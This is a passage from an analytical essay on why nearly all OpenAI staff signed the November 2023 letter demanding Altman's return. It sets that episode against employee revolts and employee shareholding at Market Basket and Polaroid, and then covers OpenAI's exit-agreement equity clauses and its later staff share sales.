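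Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay and equity (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Such offers made the threat to leave more believable, but they didn't make anyone keen to carry it out.

Another possible outcome was that the board and nearly all the employees stayed and Shear ran the company. If investors had then cut their valuation of OpenAI by a quarter, the employee in the example would have held units worth $3 million. On these assumptions, most of her loss in the half-empty company comes from her colleagues leaving, not from Altman's absence.

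Toner said that staff heard from early on that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She objected that these had never been the only options and pointed out, correctly, that the eventual settlement was neither. But the prediction of collapse was partly self-fulfilling, because each employee who announced a departure made staying worse for the rest. By Monday, employees could believe that OpenAI might fall apart without anyone misleading them.

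### One signature among 770

In the example, Altman's return is worth $2.8 million more to the employee than the half-empty company. If he returns, she receives that money whether or not she signed the letter. Her decision therefore depends on the chance that her signature changes the outcome, which is tiny when hundreds of colleagues are signing. If that chance is one in 10,000, her expected gain from signing is $280.

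Economists call this the free-rider problem. When a group shares a benefit, each member can leave the effort to the others. The employee's $4 million gives her a strong reason to hope the letter succeeds but almost no reason to sign it, unless signing involves very little effort and risk or refusing would harm her.

Signing carried little risk, since the letter's loose wording committed nobody to leaving and a board could hardly punish 700 people at once. Refusing might be risky if Altman won. Suppose she also has $1 million in unvested units and thinks that being one of a few dozen holdouts would add two percentage points to her risk of losing her job before they vest. That is an expected loss of $20,000, about 70 times the gain from signing. A slight worry about her standing at work is therefore a stronger reason to sign than a large payout that her signature can barely affect.

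The same reasoning applies to nobler motives. A researcher who admired Altman or feared for OpenAI's mission was no more likely to change the outcome by signing than one who wanted money from the share sale. Yet people often sign petitions and vote because they want to say what they think or feel they should do their part. The reasoning also fails for prominent signatories such as Murati and Sutskever, who could each reasonably expect their names to bring in many others.

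### How a few names become nearly everyone

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model shows how this can happen. In the model, each person in a group has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts first.

In a hypothetical group of ten employees, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must sign the letter before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first employee signs unprompted, which is enough for the second, whose signature is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would sign, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures. The letter would end with one name, even though this group's opinions are almost identical to the original group's. If an organiser then persuaded one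 of the people waiting for two signatures to sign at once, the other eight would follow in turn.

The 747 signatures out of 770 at OpenAI therefore do not measure how many people felt strongly. In the ten-person example, the last person signed only because nine others had. A letter signed by nearly everyone may come from a company full of enthusiasts, or from one with a few enthusiasts and many people who did not want to be left out.

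Microsoft's offer and the signatures of Murati and Sutskever made signing early less risky, which would have lowered staff's thresholds for signing that Sunday night. Staff could also watch the total rise through Monday. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, counted nearly 600 names. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, posted a figure of about 650, which The Decoder soon updated to 730.

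The model predicts a rising total, but the total would also have risen if people had slept through the drafting and signed when they read the letter in the morning. The published counts can't distinguish the two explanations. Granovetter's thresholds also leave out how the risk to an employee changes as others sign, which probably mattered at OpenAI. Signing exposes her when few others have signed, but not signing exposes her once nearly everyone has, so the last hundred or so people may have been responding to a different danger from the first hundred.

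### Weighing the motives

Money is the reason for signing with the most direct testimony behind it. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Founders and executives were not the only ones who held such sums. Sohail's summary gives typical base salaries of $300,000 and an equity package of $2 million over four years. An engineer's package of that size, granted at April's price, would have been worth more than $6 million on paper at the Thrive price, though most of it would not yet have vested.

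Yet the interviews were anonymous, and the staff who talked to reporters may not have been typical. Signing was also an awkward choice for anyone who wanted only to protect the sale, because the letter threatened mass resignation, the one move that would certainly have ended it. Such people might have signed as a bluff, but that explanation fits less well for the dozens who had already announced their resignations on Sunday night. At least some of them seem to have been ready to give up a great deal of money.

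Personal loyalty to Altman could explain those resignations and the hearts that employees posted all weekend, but not the signatures of Murati and Sutskever, who had both supplied evidence against him. Sohail reports that staff had not formed a "cult-like relationship" with Altman. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* takes the view that a vast majority of employees preferred working at a more traditional start-up to the cautious laboratory that the nonprofit's founders had described. If so, many signed to preserve the kind of company Altman was building, and might have accepted another chief executive who promised to continue it.

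Fear that OpenAI would collapse is the motive with the broadest support, because people on both sides of the dispute described it. Murati and Sutskever both testified to it, and Toner said that "a lot of people" didn't want the company to fall apart, "us included". It is also the hardest motive to separate from money. An employee with vested units could lose her colleagues, her project and her savings if the company collapsed, and she may not have known which loss worried her most.

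The board's silence was a real grievance, particularly in the first two days. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit. An explanation might still have been enough then, but by Monday the staff were demanding Altman's return whatever the explanation was. Anger at the silence therefore explains how the revolt began better than it explains what the staff demanded in the end.

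The best witness on pressure is someone who resisted it. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so". He was no defender of the directors. By Monday morning he thought they should probably resign, because they had lost the employees' trust. His complaint was that the letter did not call for an independent board. (It did ask for two "lead independent directors", but it also suggested who they might be.)

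Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should go but would not sign, so the signature count is not an exact measure of support for the demands. Some signatories presumably had doubts about the demands and signed anyway. Several of the employees Business Insider interviewed said they had felt pressured.

He also had nothing to sell to Thrive in November 2023, because none of his units had vested. He had still not quite reached his one-year cliff when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. This fits the explanation that staff signed for the money, but he may just care less about money than most people do. When he left, he turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it.

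Toner thought employees' fear of Altman had been badly under-reported. She said some had seen him retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences could not speak up once colleagues began calling for his return. If he stayed in power, she said, it would "make their lives miserable". She also said the two executives who complained to the board had not felt comfortable doing so before that autumn.

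Toner named none of the frightened employees, and she had an interest in showing that the letter did not reflect the staff's real opinion. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* found that several of her other charges rested on testimony without supporting documents. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

What happened to the holdouts gives her only modest support. Aschenbrenner said that in the meeting before his dismissal, a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board events. But OpenAI told employees that it had dismissed him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that the company also cited an earlier warning over a security memo he had sent to board members. His refusal to sign was at most one of several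 reasons for his dismissal. He recalled that the two most senior people who had not signed were "Andrej and Jan" (Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike), and that both had since left. Sutskever, who did sign, had also left.

Fear of retaliation from Altman is unlikely to have motivated the first employees who signed. Late on Sunday, Shear was in charge and Altman was on his way to Microsoft, so he seemed to have gone for good and staff had no reason to fear him. His return became likely only after hundreds of people had signed, at which point fear of him could have persuaded the last signers.

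Most signatories probably wanted what the letter asked for. They believed the company was about to collapse, and anyone with vested units stood to lose money if it did. Pressure and fear better explain why 747 people signed when 500 or 600 would have made the same point. If that is right, the staff's support for Altman was real but weaker than the near-unanimous letter suggested.

### The company's price and its chief executive

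Equity gives employees an interest in their company's value, but it gives them an interest in keeping a particular chief executive only while buyers believe that value depends on him. The employee who thought little of Altman as a manager wanted him back for the sake of the valuation. Altman had told the US Senate six months earlier that he had no equity in OpenAI, so the staff had a much larger direct financial stake in its valuation than he did.

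In November 2023 the two interests coincided almost completely. The buyers had set their price for a company run by Altman, and they had not yet paid. No successor had won their confidence. Murati might have, but she was trying to bring Altman back, and few investors could have formed a view of Shear overnight. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, so the company could lose its researchers along with him.

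Under other conditions, the same units would turn staff against a chief executive. If investors had discovered a fraud, or had decided that someone else would run the company better, employees with a sale pending would have had good reason to want a quick dismissal. Staff equity might also work against a chief executive who turned down a lucrative contract on safety grounds. Equity reliably gives employees a reason to side with investors. Thrive had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its decision whether to buy would set the value of units held by several hundred people who could threaten to resign.

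A mission board in that position has more to fear from a chief executive whom investors admire than from one who is only popular with staff. It could make the share sale less dependent on the chief executive by having a successor ready whom the buyers would accept, but the people it consults to find one may tell the chief executive.

### Records that could separate the explanations

OpenAI should have records of what equity each employee held in November 2023, and the shared letter may have recorded when each person signed. Comparing the two would explain much of why staff signed. If money was the main reason, people with large vested holdings should have signed earlier than colleagues with little to sell. If managers drove the signing, members of each team should have signed soon after its head. People who signed before Microsoft's offer was public took the greatest risk, so loyalty and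 anger at the board should show up among them.

One way to test whether the pending sale led staff to sign is to compare employees who barely qualified to sell with those who barely missed out. This would be possible if Thrive's offer had a cutoff like the two-year holding rule that Fortune reported for the later SoftBank sale. Employees within a few weeks of the cutoff would have known Altman for about the same time and felt much the same about the board, so if those who could sell signed sooner, the pending sale would be the likely reason. Simply comparing rich and poor employees would be misleading because those with the most vested units had usually worked with Altman the longest.

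To test whether staff signed for fear of retaliation, OpenAI would have to compare the 23 or so holdouts with signatories of similar rank and performance, and see who received promotions, new equity grants or invitations to later sales over the following two years. With so few holdouts, only a large difference would stand out. An anonymous survey in December 2023 would have been more informative, because it could have asked staff whether they would have supported the same statement in a secret ballot.

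## Staff revolts and employee ownership at companies outside AI

Only OpenAI could run those tests, but other industries offer a cruder way to check whether staff will rally to a dismissed chief executive when they own none of the company. Staff at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, walked out in support of theirs in 2014. When he lost the job again in 2025, no comparable walkout followed.

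### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket then had 71 stores, 25,000 employees, no union and nine shareholders, all members of the Demoulas family. Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive since 2008, belonged to the branch that owned 49.5% of the company. His cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the branch that owned the rest. Arthur T. controlled the board for years because one relative from the other branch voted with him. After she changed sides, the new majority curbed his powers, approved a $300 million shareholder dividend that he opposed, and fired him on 23 June 2014.

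The staff owned no shares but had money at stake. *We Are Market Basket*, a teaching case from MIT's business school (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), reports that the company paid between 15% and 20% of an eligible employee's annual pay into a profit-sharing fund. By the end of 2014 the fund held more than $612 million. If about 6,600 people qualified, as in 2009, that averages roughly $93,000 each. All employees, including part-timers, also received several bonuses a year, and Arthur T. decided their size. Full-time clerks earned $12 an hour when the state minimum was $8, as OnLabor's *A Backgrounder* notes.

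None of this legally depended on who ran the company. But employees could reasonably doubt that the directors behind the $300 million dividend would be as generous, and many feared that the cousins would sell the chain.

On 16 July, headquarters staff gave the board one day to reinstate him. On 18 July, most of the 200 office workers, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. They were about 2% of the workforce, but the stores could not restock without them. Store employees picketed in their free time and urged customers to shop elsewhere. Within two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90%. The board fired eight managers it blamed for the protest. The two outsiders it had hired as joint chief executives set deadlines for returning to work, but the protesters ignored them. Few people came to a job fair held to hire replacements.

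The protesters went six weeks without pay. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Delaware judge who later reviewed these events (Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*). The stores sold very little, but accounts differ on whether they closed. A former director testified that every store eventually did, whereas Ton and colleagues write that they all stayed open.

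The protest ended on 27 August, when Arthur T. and his three sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed. The staff got their chief executive back, but the company, which had been debt-free, now owed a great deal. The protest had made the company so expensive to hold that the cousins, who had been trying to sell a large stake since 2010, accepted an offer from inside the family. The decision to sell still belonged to the owners, and the protest might have ended differently if Arthur T.'s side had been unable to raise the money.

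Accounts differ on how much of the revolt Arthur T. organised himself. The MIT case describes a broad coalition of managers, clerks, suppliers and customers, but Kochan, who co-wrote it, openly admired the protesters. In *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (Kochan 2014), published the day after the settlement, he thanked them for "the best labor lesson of this century to date". Laster, who heard Arthur T. testify and often did not believe him, concluded that he had led the walkout while taking care to be able to deny it. Before the firing, Arthur T. had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins dismissed him. Altman did something similar but milder when he messaged Murati about when to send the staff letter. Still, Arthur T.'s encouragement alone does not explain why hundreds of people stayed out for six weeks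 without wages.

The Market Basket protests show that staff do not need equity to fight for a dismissed chief executive. They are much weaker evidence that staff will do so with no financial interest at all, because the protesters had good jobs and generous retirement savings to protect.

### The second removal, in 2025

After the buyout, each sister owned about 20% of the company, Arthur T. owned about 28%, and a family trust held the rest. The sisters came to feel that he was shutting them out. Starting in 2019, they used their combined majority to appoint outside directors, who made up a majority of the board by October 2023.

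These directors objected that he would not give them budgets or let other executives speak to them, and that he wanted one of his children to succeed him. They did not think he ran the shops badly. In private notes, one of them gave him an A for managing the business and a D for his handling of the family and the succession. In August 2024 the directors handed him a written list of changes. At a meeting the following January he pounded the table and asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

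The directors feared another walkout and prepared for one. Jay Hachigian, who soon became chair, sounded out a possible interim chief executive. He and a colleague also asked a recently retired manager whether staff would revolt, and the manager doubted it. In April 2025 the directors heard from two people that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides. Around the same time, Arthur T. paid staff a $15 million bonus in thanks for 2014 without telling the board. The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded his last ally on the board. On 28 May they suspended him with pay. They also suspended his lieutenants, children and brother-in-law. They fired him on 9 September, after an investigation and a failed mediation.

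Two suspended lieutenants defied the board by visiting more than 25 company sites to drum up support. A retired insurance executive called for a boycott in the *Boston Globe*, and Arthur T.'s publicists spread the article. But eight weeks into the suspension, customers still had no clear instructions, according to GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025), and even two executives the board had fired called boycotting a personal choice. The Salem News (2025) found a flagship store full of shoppers during Christmas week. Laster wrote in April 2026 that the company was "performing well" without Arthur T. It kept expanding, with a store due to open that November in Scarborough, Maine (WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026)). Arthur T.'s team had bought a site in the same town in 2024 and told the directors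 only minutes before telling the public.

Employees had profit sharing but owned no shares in both 2014 and 2025, so ownership cannot explain why they revolted only in 2014. The board's treatment of the organisers is a more likely explanation. In 2014 it fired Arthur T. and two senior executives but left most of his managers at work for more than three weeks, with access to the staff and the warehouses. In 2025 it removed the likely leaders along with him. It also suspended him with pay at first, which gave his supporters less to react to than a firing, and they had three months to get used to his absence before the board fired him.

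Employees also had less to fear in 2025. In 2014 the board had brought in outsiders from the grocery company Albertsons and the electronics chain Radio Shack. In 2025 existing executives ran the business, the finance chief became interim chief executive, and Hachigian publicly promised that profit-sharing and bonuses would not change. Unlike the cousins, the sisters were not looking for a buyer, so a shutdown offered no obvious way to bring back the ousted chief executive.

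Loyalty may have faded. In June 2025 Jeff LeBlanc, writing for a local news site, asked a long-serving employee about walking out again, and the employee said yes. A younger colleague, who did not remember 2014, asked, "Why's it on us?" Two interviews are weak evidence, but the retired manager's doubts also suggest that loyalty had faded, and they date from before the suspensions. One company's history is not enough to separate these causes, though the early suspensions and the promise about pay probably mattered most.

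Arthur T. argued in court that the directors had acted for his sisters and not for the company, but Laster ruled against him. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that directors may dismiss a successful chief executive without warning, act on credible reports without checking every rumour, and keep their plans from a colleague who would leak them. OpenAI's directors had been just as secretive, but Market Basket's had also spent nine months raising their complaints with the chief executive before they suspended him, and they had people ready to run the company who did not want him back.

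### Polaroid and Shamrock

Unlike Market Basket's staff, Polaroid's employees had shares they could use in a fight for control, because the company gave them some when it faced a possible takeover. In the summer of 1988 Shamrock Holdings, an investment company owned by Roy Disney's family, bought almost 5% of the camera maker and asked to meet its managers. In July Polaroid's board approved an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that buys company shares and gradually allocates them to employees. The trust paid $300 million for about 14% of the stock. Employees covered much of the cost by giving up pay and benefits, including 5% of their salaries. The board had been considering a far smaller plan before Shamrock appeared.

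The plan's size mattered because a new Delaware law barred anyone who bought 15% or more of a company without its board's approval from merging with it for three years. A bidder that had borrowed heavily usually needed a merger to get at the company's cash. It could escape the ban by going straight to 85% of the voting stock in a single offer. The plan's shares counted towards the total because employees could decide confidentially whether to sell them. If the employees refused, Shamrock could buy every share outside the plan and still own only 86%, so other shareholders with little more than 1% of the stock could defeat the bid by refusing too.

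Shamrock sued, and in *Shamrock Holdings v. Polaroid* (1989) the judge, Carolyn Berger, criticised how hurriedly the directors had approved the plan but let it stand. She found it fair to the other shareholders because employees were largely paying for it, and reasoned that a bidder could still try to win the employees over. Polaroid then sold $300 million of preferred stock to a friendly investor and began buying back $1.1 billion of its ordinary shares. Berger allowed both, and Shamrock gave up in March 1989.

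Polaroid's staff played a mostly passive part in the defense. They did not have to sign anything or stop work, and some would no doubt have sold at Shamrock's final price of $45 a share. The employee stock plan worked because Shamrock could not count on enough of them selling. The plan also tied employees' savings to the managers' later performance. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and the shares became almost worthless.

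### Why managers and workers take the same side

The economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin gave a general explanation in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005). Their model has a manager who owns a small part of the company, workers who want good wages, outside shareholders who own most of the stock, and a raider who may try to buy them out. The manager gets private benefits from running the company, such as status and power, and would lose them in a takeover.

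The manager sets wages but bears only a small part of their cost. In a hypothetical example, the manager owns 2% of the company and values the job at $5 million. Generous contracts that cost shareholders $100 million cost the manager $2 million. If the contracts deter the raider, the manager keeps the job and comes out $3 million ahead. With a 5% stake the manager would break even, and with 10% would lose $5 million. Pagano and Volpin therefore predict that companies pay higher wages where managers own less.

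High wages can protect a manager from a takeover in two ways. Under a long-term contract, a raider cannot cut pay, so the company is a less attractive target. Without such a contract, workers who expect the raider to cut their pay have a reason to resist. They can lobby against the takeover and, if they own shares, refuse to sell.

Suppose a worker owns shares worth $50,000 and a raider offers 40% more than the market price. She would gain $20,000 by selling. If she expects the raider to cut her pay by $6,000 a year for five years, a successful takeover would cost her $30,000, so she wants it to fail. But if she owned shares worth $100,000, she would gain $40,000 by selling and would want the takeover to succeed. In this model, workers support the manager because of their wages. Shares let them act on that support, but a large enough holding makes them side with the raider.

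Market Basket fits the model only in part. Its workers feared for their pay under new control, and they resisted. But Arthur T.'s side of the family owned nearly half the company and so bore nearly half the cost of every bonus, which under the model should have made him a much stingier employer. He may have been generous because it was good business. The chain's operating margin in 2012 was 7.2%, against 4.1% at its competitor Stop & Shop.

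### Evidence from larger samples

In *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?* (1999), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether wages change when managers are better protected from takeovers. During the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in those states, wherever they did business, so the economists could compare wages at protected and unprotected companies before and after each law. Annual wages at the protected companies rose by 1% to 2% relative to the others.

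This shows that managers who are safer from takeovers pay higher wages, which Pagano and Volpin's reasoning does not easily explain. A manager whom the law already protects has less need of the workers' help, so on that reasoning alone wages might have fallen. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue instead that managers let wages rise when shareholders put less pressure on them. Both motives may operate at once.

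*Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014), by E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet, uses US Census Bureau data on individual workplaces to track what happened after public companies adopted employee stock ownership plans. Plans holding less than 5% of the shares benefited both workers and shareholders at companies with a moderate number of employees. The gains were weaker at companies with very large workforces, where one person's effort hardly affects the share price. Larger plans had little effect on average, even though they gave staff a bigger stake. Kim and Ouimet's explanation is that companies often set up large plans for other reasons, such as saving cash on wages or allying with workers against a takeover. Polaroid's 14% plan is an example.

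In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck compared public companies where employees held a substantial block of votes with companies where they did not. The companies with voting employees took fewer risks, invested less for the long term and grew more slowly. At first sight this contradicts the argument in *Amoral Drift* that equity makes staff favour risky, profitable courses. The likely reason is that most of these employees still lived on their wages, so a secure job mattered more to them than a higher share price. OpenAI's researchers held units worth many times their salaries, and for them the balance could easily tip the other way. (A comparison of this kind also cannot rule out that slow-growing companies are more likely to give their workers shares.)

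### Votes, stoppages and resignations

The alliance between managers and workers that Pagano and Volpin describe carries over to OpenAI, but equity plays a different role. In their model, workers back the manager to protect high wages, and use their shares to do so. At OpenAI, PPUs made up most of the pay, and their price seemed to depend on Altman. They gave staff the same motive to back him that high wages give workers in the model, but without the votes that Polaroid's employees had.

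That made OpenAI's staff dependent on a threat to leave. A Polaroid employee could help stop a takeover by keeping her shares, without risking her job, and could do the same against the next bidder. A threat to leave is convincing only while employees have somewhere to go, and they can't use it again once they have left. However, Polaroid's employees could at most have blocked a buyer with their 14%, and could not have dismissed the board in a weekend.

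Market Basket's protesters stopped work but intended to return. They did not threaten to work elsewhere, and no rival had offered to hire them all. The strike was effective because a grocer without deliveries runs out of food within days. An AI company can keep selling access to its existing models for some time after its researchers stop work, so a strike there would do damage more slowly, and losing the researchers for good is the greater threat.

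The research is a poor guide to whether staff pressure on a mission board does harm. Economists in this field mostly consider a takeover defence harmful if it lowers productivity or share value. A mission board might rightly make a decision that lowers both, and share prices cannot show whether the staff who reversed it helped or hurt the mission.

The companies in these cases also had owners, which affected how the conflicts ended. The Demoulas cousins could sell their shares for $1.6 billion and leave, whereas OpenAI's directors had no shares to sell and could settle only by giving up their seats. In 2025 the owners of about 60% of Market Basket supported the directors while Arthur T. campaigned against them. OpenAI was set up so that investors could not overrule its directors, which also meant the directors had no owners to support them when the staff revolted in November 2023.

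## OpenAI's use of staff shares after the crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used the company's dependence on them to defeat its directors. On 17 May 2024 they learned how much power the company had over their equity, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity that had already vested.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team, had resigned that week. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned", and although he gave his reasons a few days later, most former employees kept quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, traced the silence to an exit agreement that barred them from even admitting the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former staff were content or had signed away the right to complain.

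### How a departing employee could lose vested units

The process began with a separation letter, in which OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep any vested units. The agreement it gave them to sign also contained the lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of these papers for a second story on 22 May and found two cases in which the offer expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

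Most people signed. When one person refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, and any other sale it arranged, unless he signed.

The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity gave OpenAI this authority. Former employees lost their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it alone decided who could sell in a tender offer. The dismissal clause mattered even to employees with no plans to leave, because someone who argued too hard with management could lose years of past pay along with the job.

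Employers often ask departing staff for silence, but usually pay for it, for example with severance. Contract law generally requires each side to give the other something of value. In return for silence, OpenAI let employees keep units they had already earned, which cost the company nothing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity in this way was "egregious and unusual".

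Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. He had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he wanted to stay free to criticise it, though he did not yet know what he would say. He estimated that the units he was giving up were at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but few colleagues were likely to give up so much to keep a right to criticise that they might never want to use.

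### The apology and the releases

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised and wrote that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

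The documents that Vox published four days later made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Chief executives often sign long legal papers without reading every clause, so his signature makes him responsible for the terms but does not prove he knew of them. Kwon has less of an excuse, because he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence.

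Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Kokotajlo would therefore keep the equity he had expected to lose. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The one exception, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), was for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Sutskever had such an agreement.

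OpenAI's executives gave way within a week of the first story. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. That reaction is understandable, since enthusiasts for faster growth and worried safety researchers would all leave one day, and all had assumed they would keep their vested units. Staff pressure on the executives worked quickly, but the executives had threatened everyone's savings, which unites a workforce more than a safety complaint usually does.

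### Control over who may sell

The company's May promises covered the cancellation of units but did not yet guarantee that every holder could sell. Vox pointed out this gap in its story and called on OpenAI to stop excluding people from sales for criticising it or refusing to sign.

Suppose a former researcher holds units worth $2 million at the latest tender price, and the company excludes her from tender offers. She still owns every unit, but the incorporation documents let the company block other sales, so she can count on getting money for them only if OpenAI distributes profits or lists on the stock market. She puts the chance of that at one half, and because the money would be years away, she values each future dollar at 60 cents today. Her units are worth about $600,000 to her. The exclusion has cost her $1.4 million, although Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI had taken nothing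 back.

A company with this power can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. If it holds a share sale about once a year and decides each time who qualifies, a former employee thinking of criticising it in March has to consider whether she will be able to sell in October. If OpenAI then excluded her, it could give an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of buyers, and she would struggle to prove that her criticism was the real one.

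OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but an equal price is of little use to someone who can sell fewer shares or none. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that earlier offers had made it harder for former staff to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. In June 2024 OpenAI told employees it had changed its policy to let current and former staff participate equally.

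The sale to SoftBank that December nearly met this standard. Each eligible person could sell up to $10 million of stock. Holders had about $2 billion of eligible stock, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. If too many people wanted to sell, OpenAI would let current employees sell first, up to the full $10 million, and guarantee former employees only $2 million each, so any shortfall would have fallen on former employees. But working for a rival no longer seemed to disqualify anyone. Goldman noted that three of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, appeared to meet the rules.

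The clauses that Vox uncovered already existed in November 2023. If the staff had left for Microsoft as they threatened, OpenAI under Shear could have required each of them to promise lifelong silence in order to keep their vested units. This might not have deterred many people, since most of them feared the units were about to become worthless anyway, and a court might have refused to enforce such harsh terms. The clauses also make Toner's claim that some employees feared retaliation from Altman more credible, because after his return the company he ran could dismiss an employee and then take all the equity that person had earned.

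### Larger sales and larger fortunes

OpenAI's share sales grew quickly after 2024, and in 2026 the company itself became the buyer.

| Sale | Buyers | Stock sold | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Reported in August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

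The valuations overstate how much each share gained because they include money from new investors. OpenAI completed one funding round of $122 billion in March 2026.

Bloomberg described the plan in August 2025 (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*) and gave the final total in October, citing a person familiar with the sale (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*). More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a later Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency, an Irish business site. OpenAI had raised the individual limit from $10 million that autumn because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the same report. Sellers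 had to have held their shares for at least two years.

These figures come from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another. Seventy-five people selling $30 million each account for $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The other 525 or more sellers shared the remaining $4.35 billion, an average of at most about $8.3 million each. Most of the staff probably sold nothing, since OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the end of 2024 and the 600 sellers included people who had left.

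Some accounts misdate the $6.6 billion staff share sale, which took place in October 2025. 李's *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese report on the 2026 buyback, dates it to October 2024. The mistake may come from the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised from investors that month, which went to the company rather than to people selling their shares.

Unlike in the earlier transactions, OpenAI bought the shares from current and former staff itself in 2026, without outside investors, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In November 2023, the staff's payout had depended on Thrive, which wanted Altman in charge. If a company can pay for its own buyback, its directors could dismiss a chief executive and promise on the same day to buy employees' shares at the last agreed price. This would remove one reason for staff to revolt, at least for the shares the company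 could afford. Buybacks also give more power to the executives who persuade the board when to hold one and whom to include.

### The former employees who opposed the restructuring

While its staff were growing richer, OpenAI was trying to change what they owned. It had proposed to end the charity's control of its business and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

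On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request. The signatories argued that giving up the charity's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

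According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), the former employees also wrote that ending the charity's control would betray employees and donors who had joined or given money because of OpenAI's commitments. The Decoder reported that they said the nonprofit structure had been essential for recruiting people who cared about safety. On this view, the charity's control was part of what OpenAI had offered employees, along with salary and units. An employee who had turned down a better-paid job for that reason could not recover the lost pay if the company later dropped the commitment.

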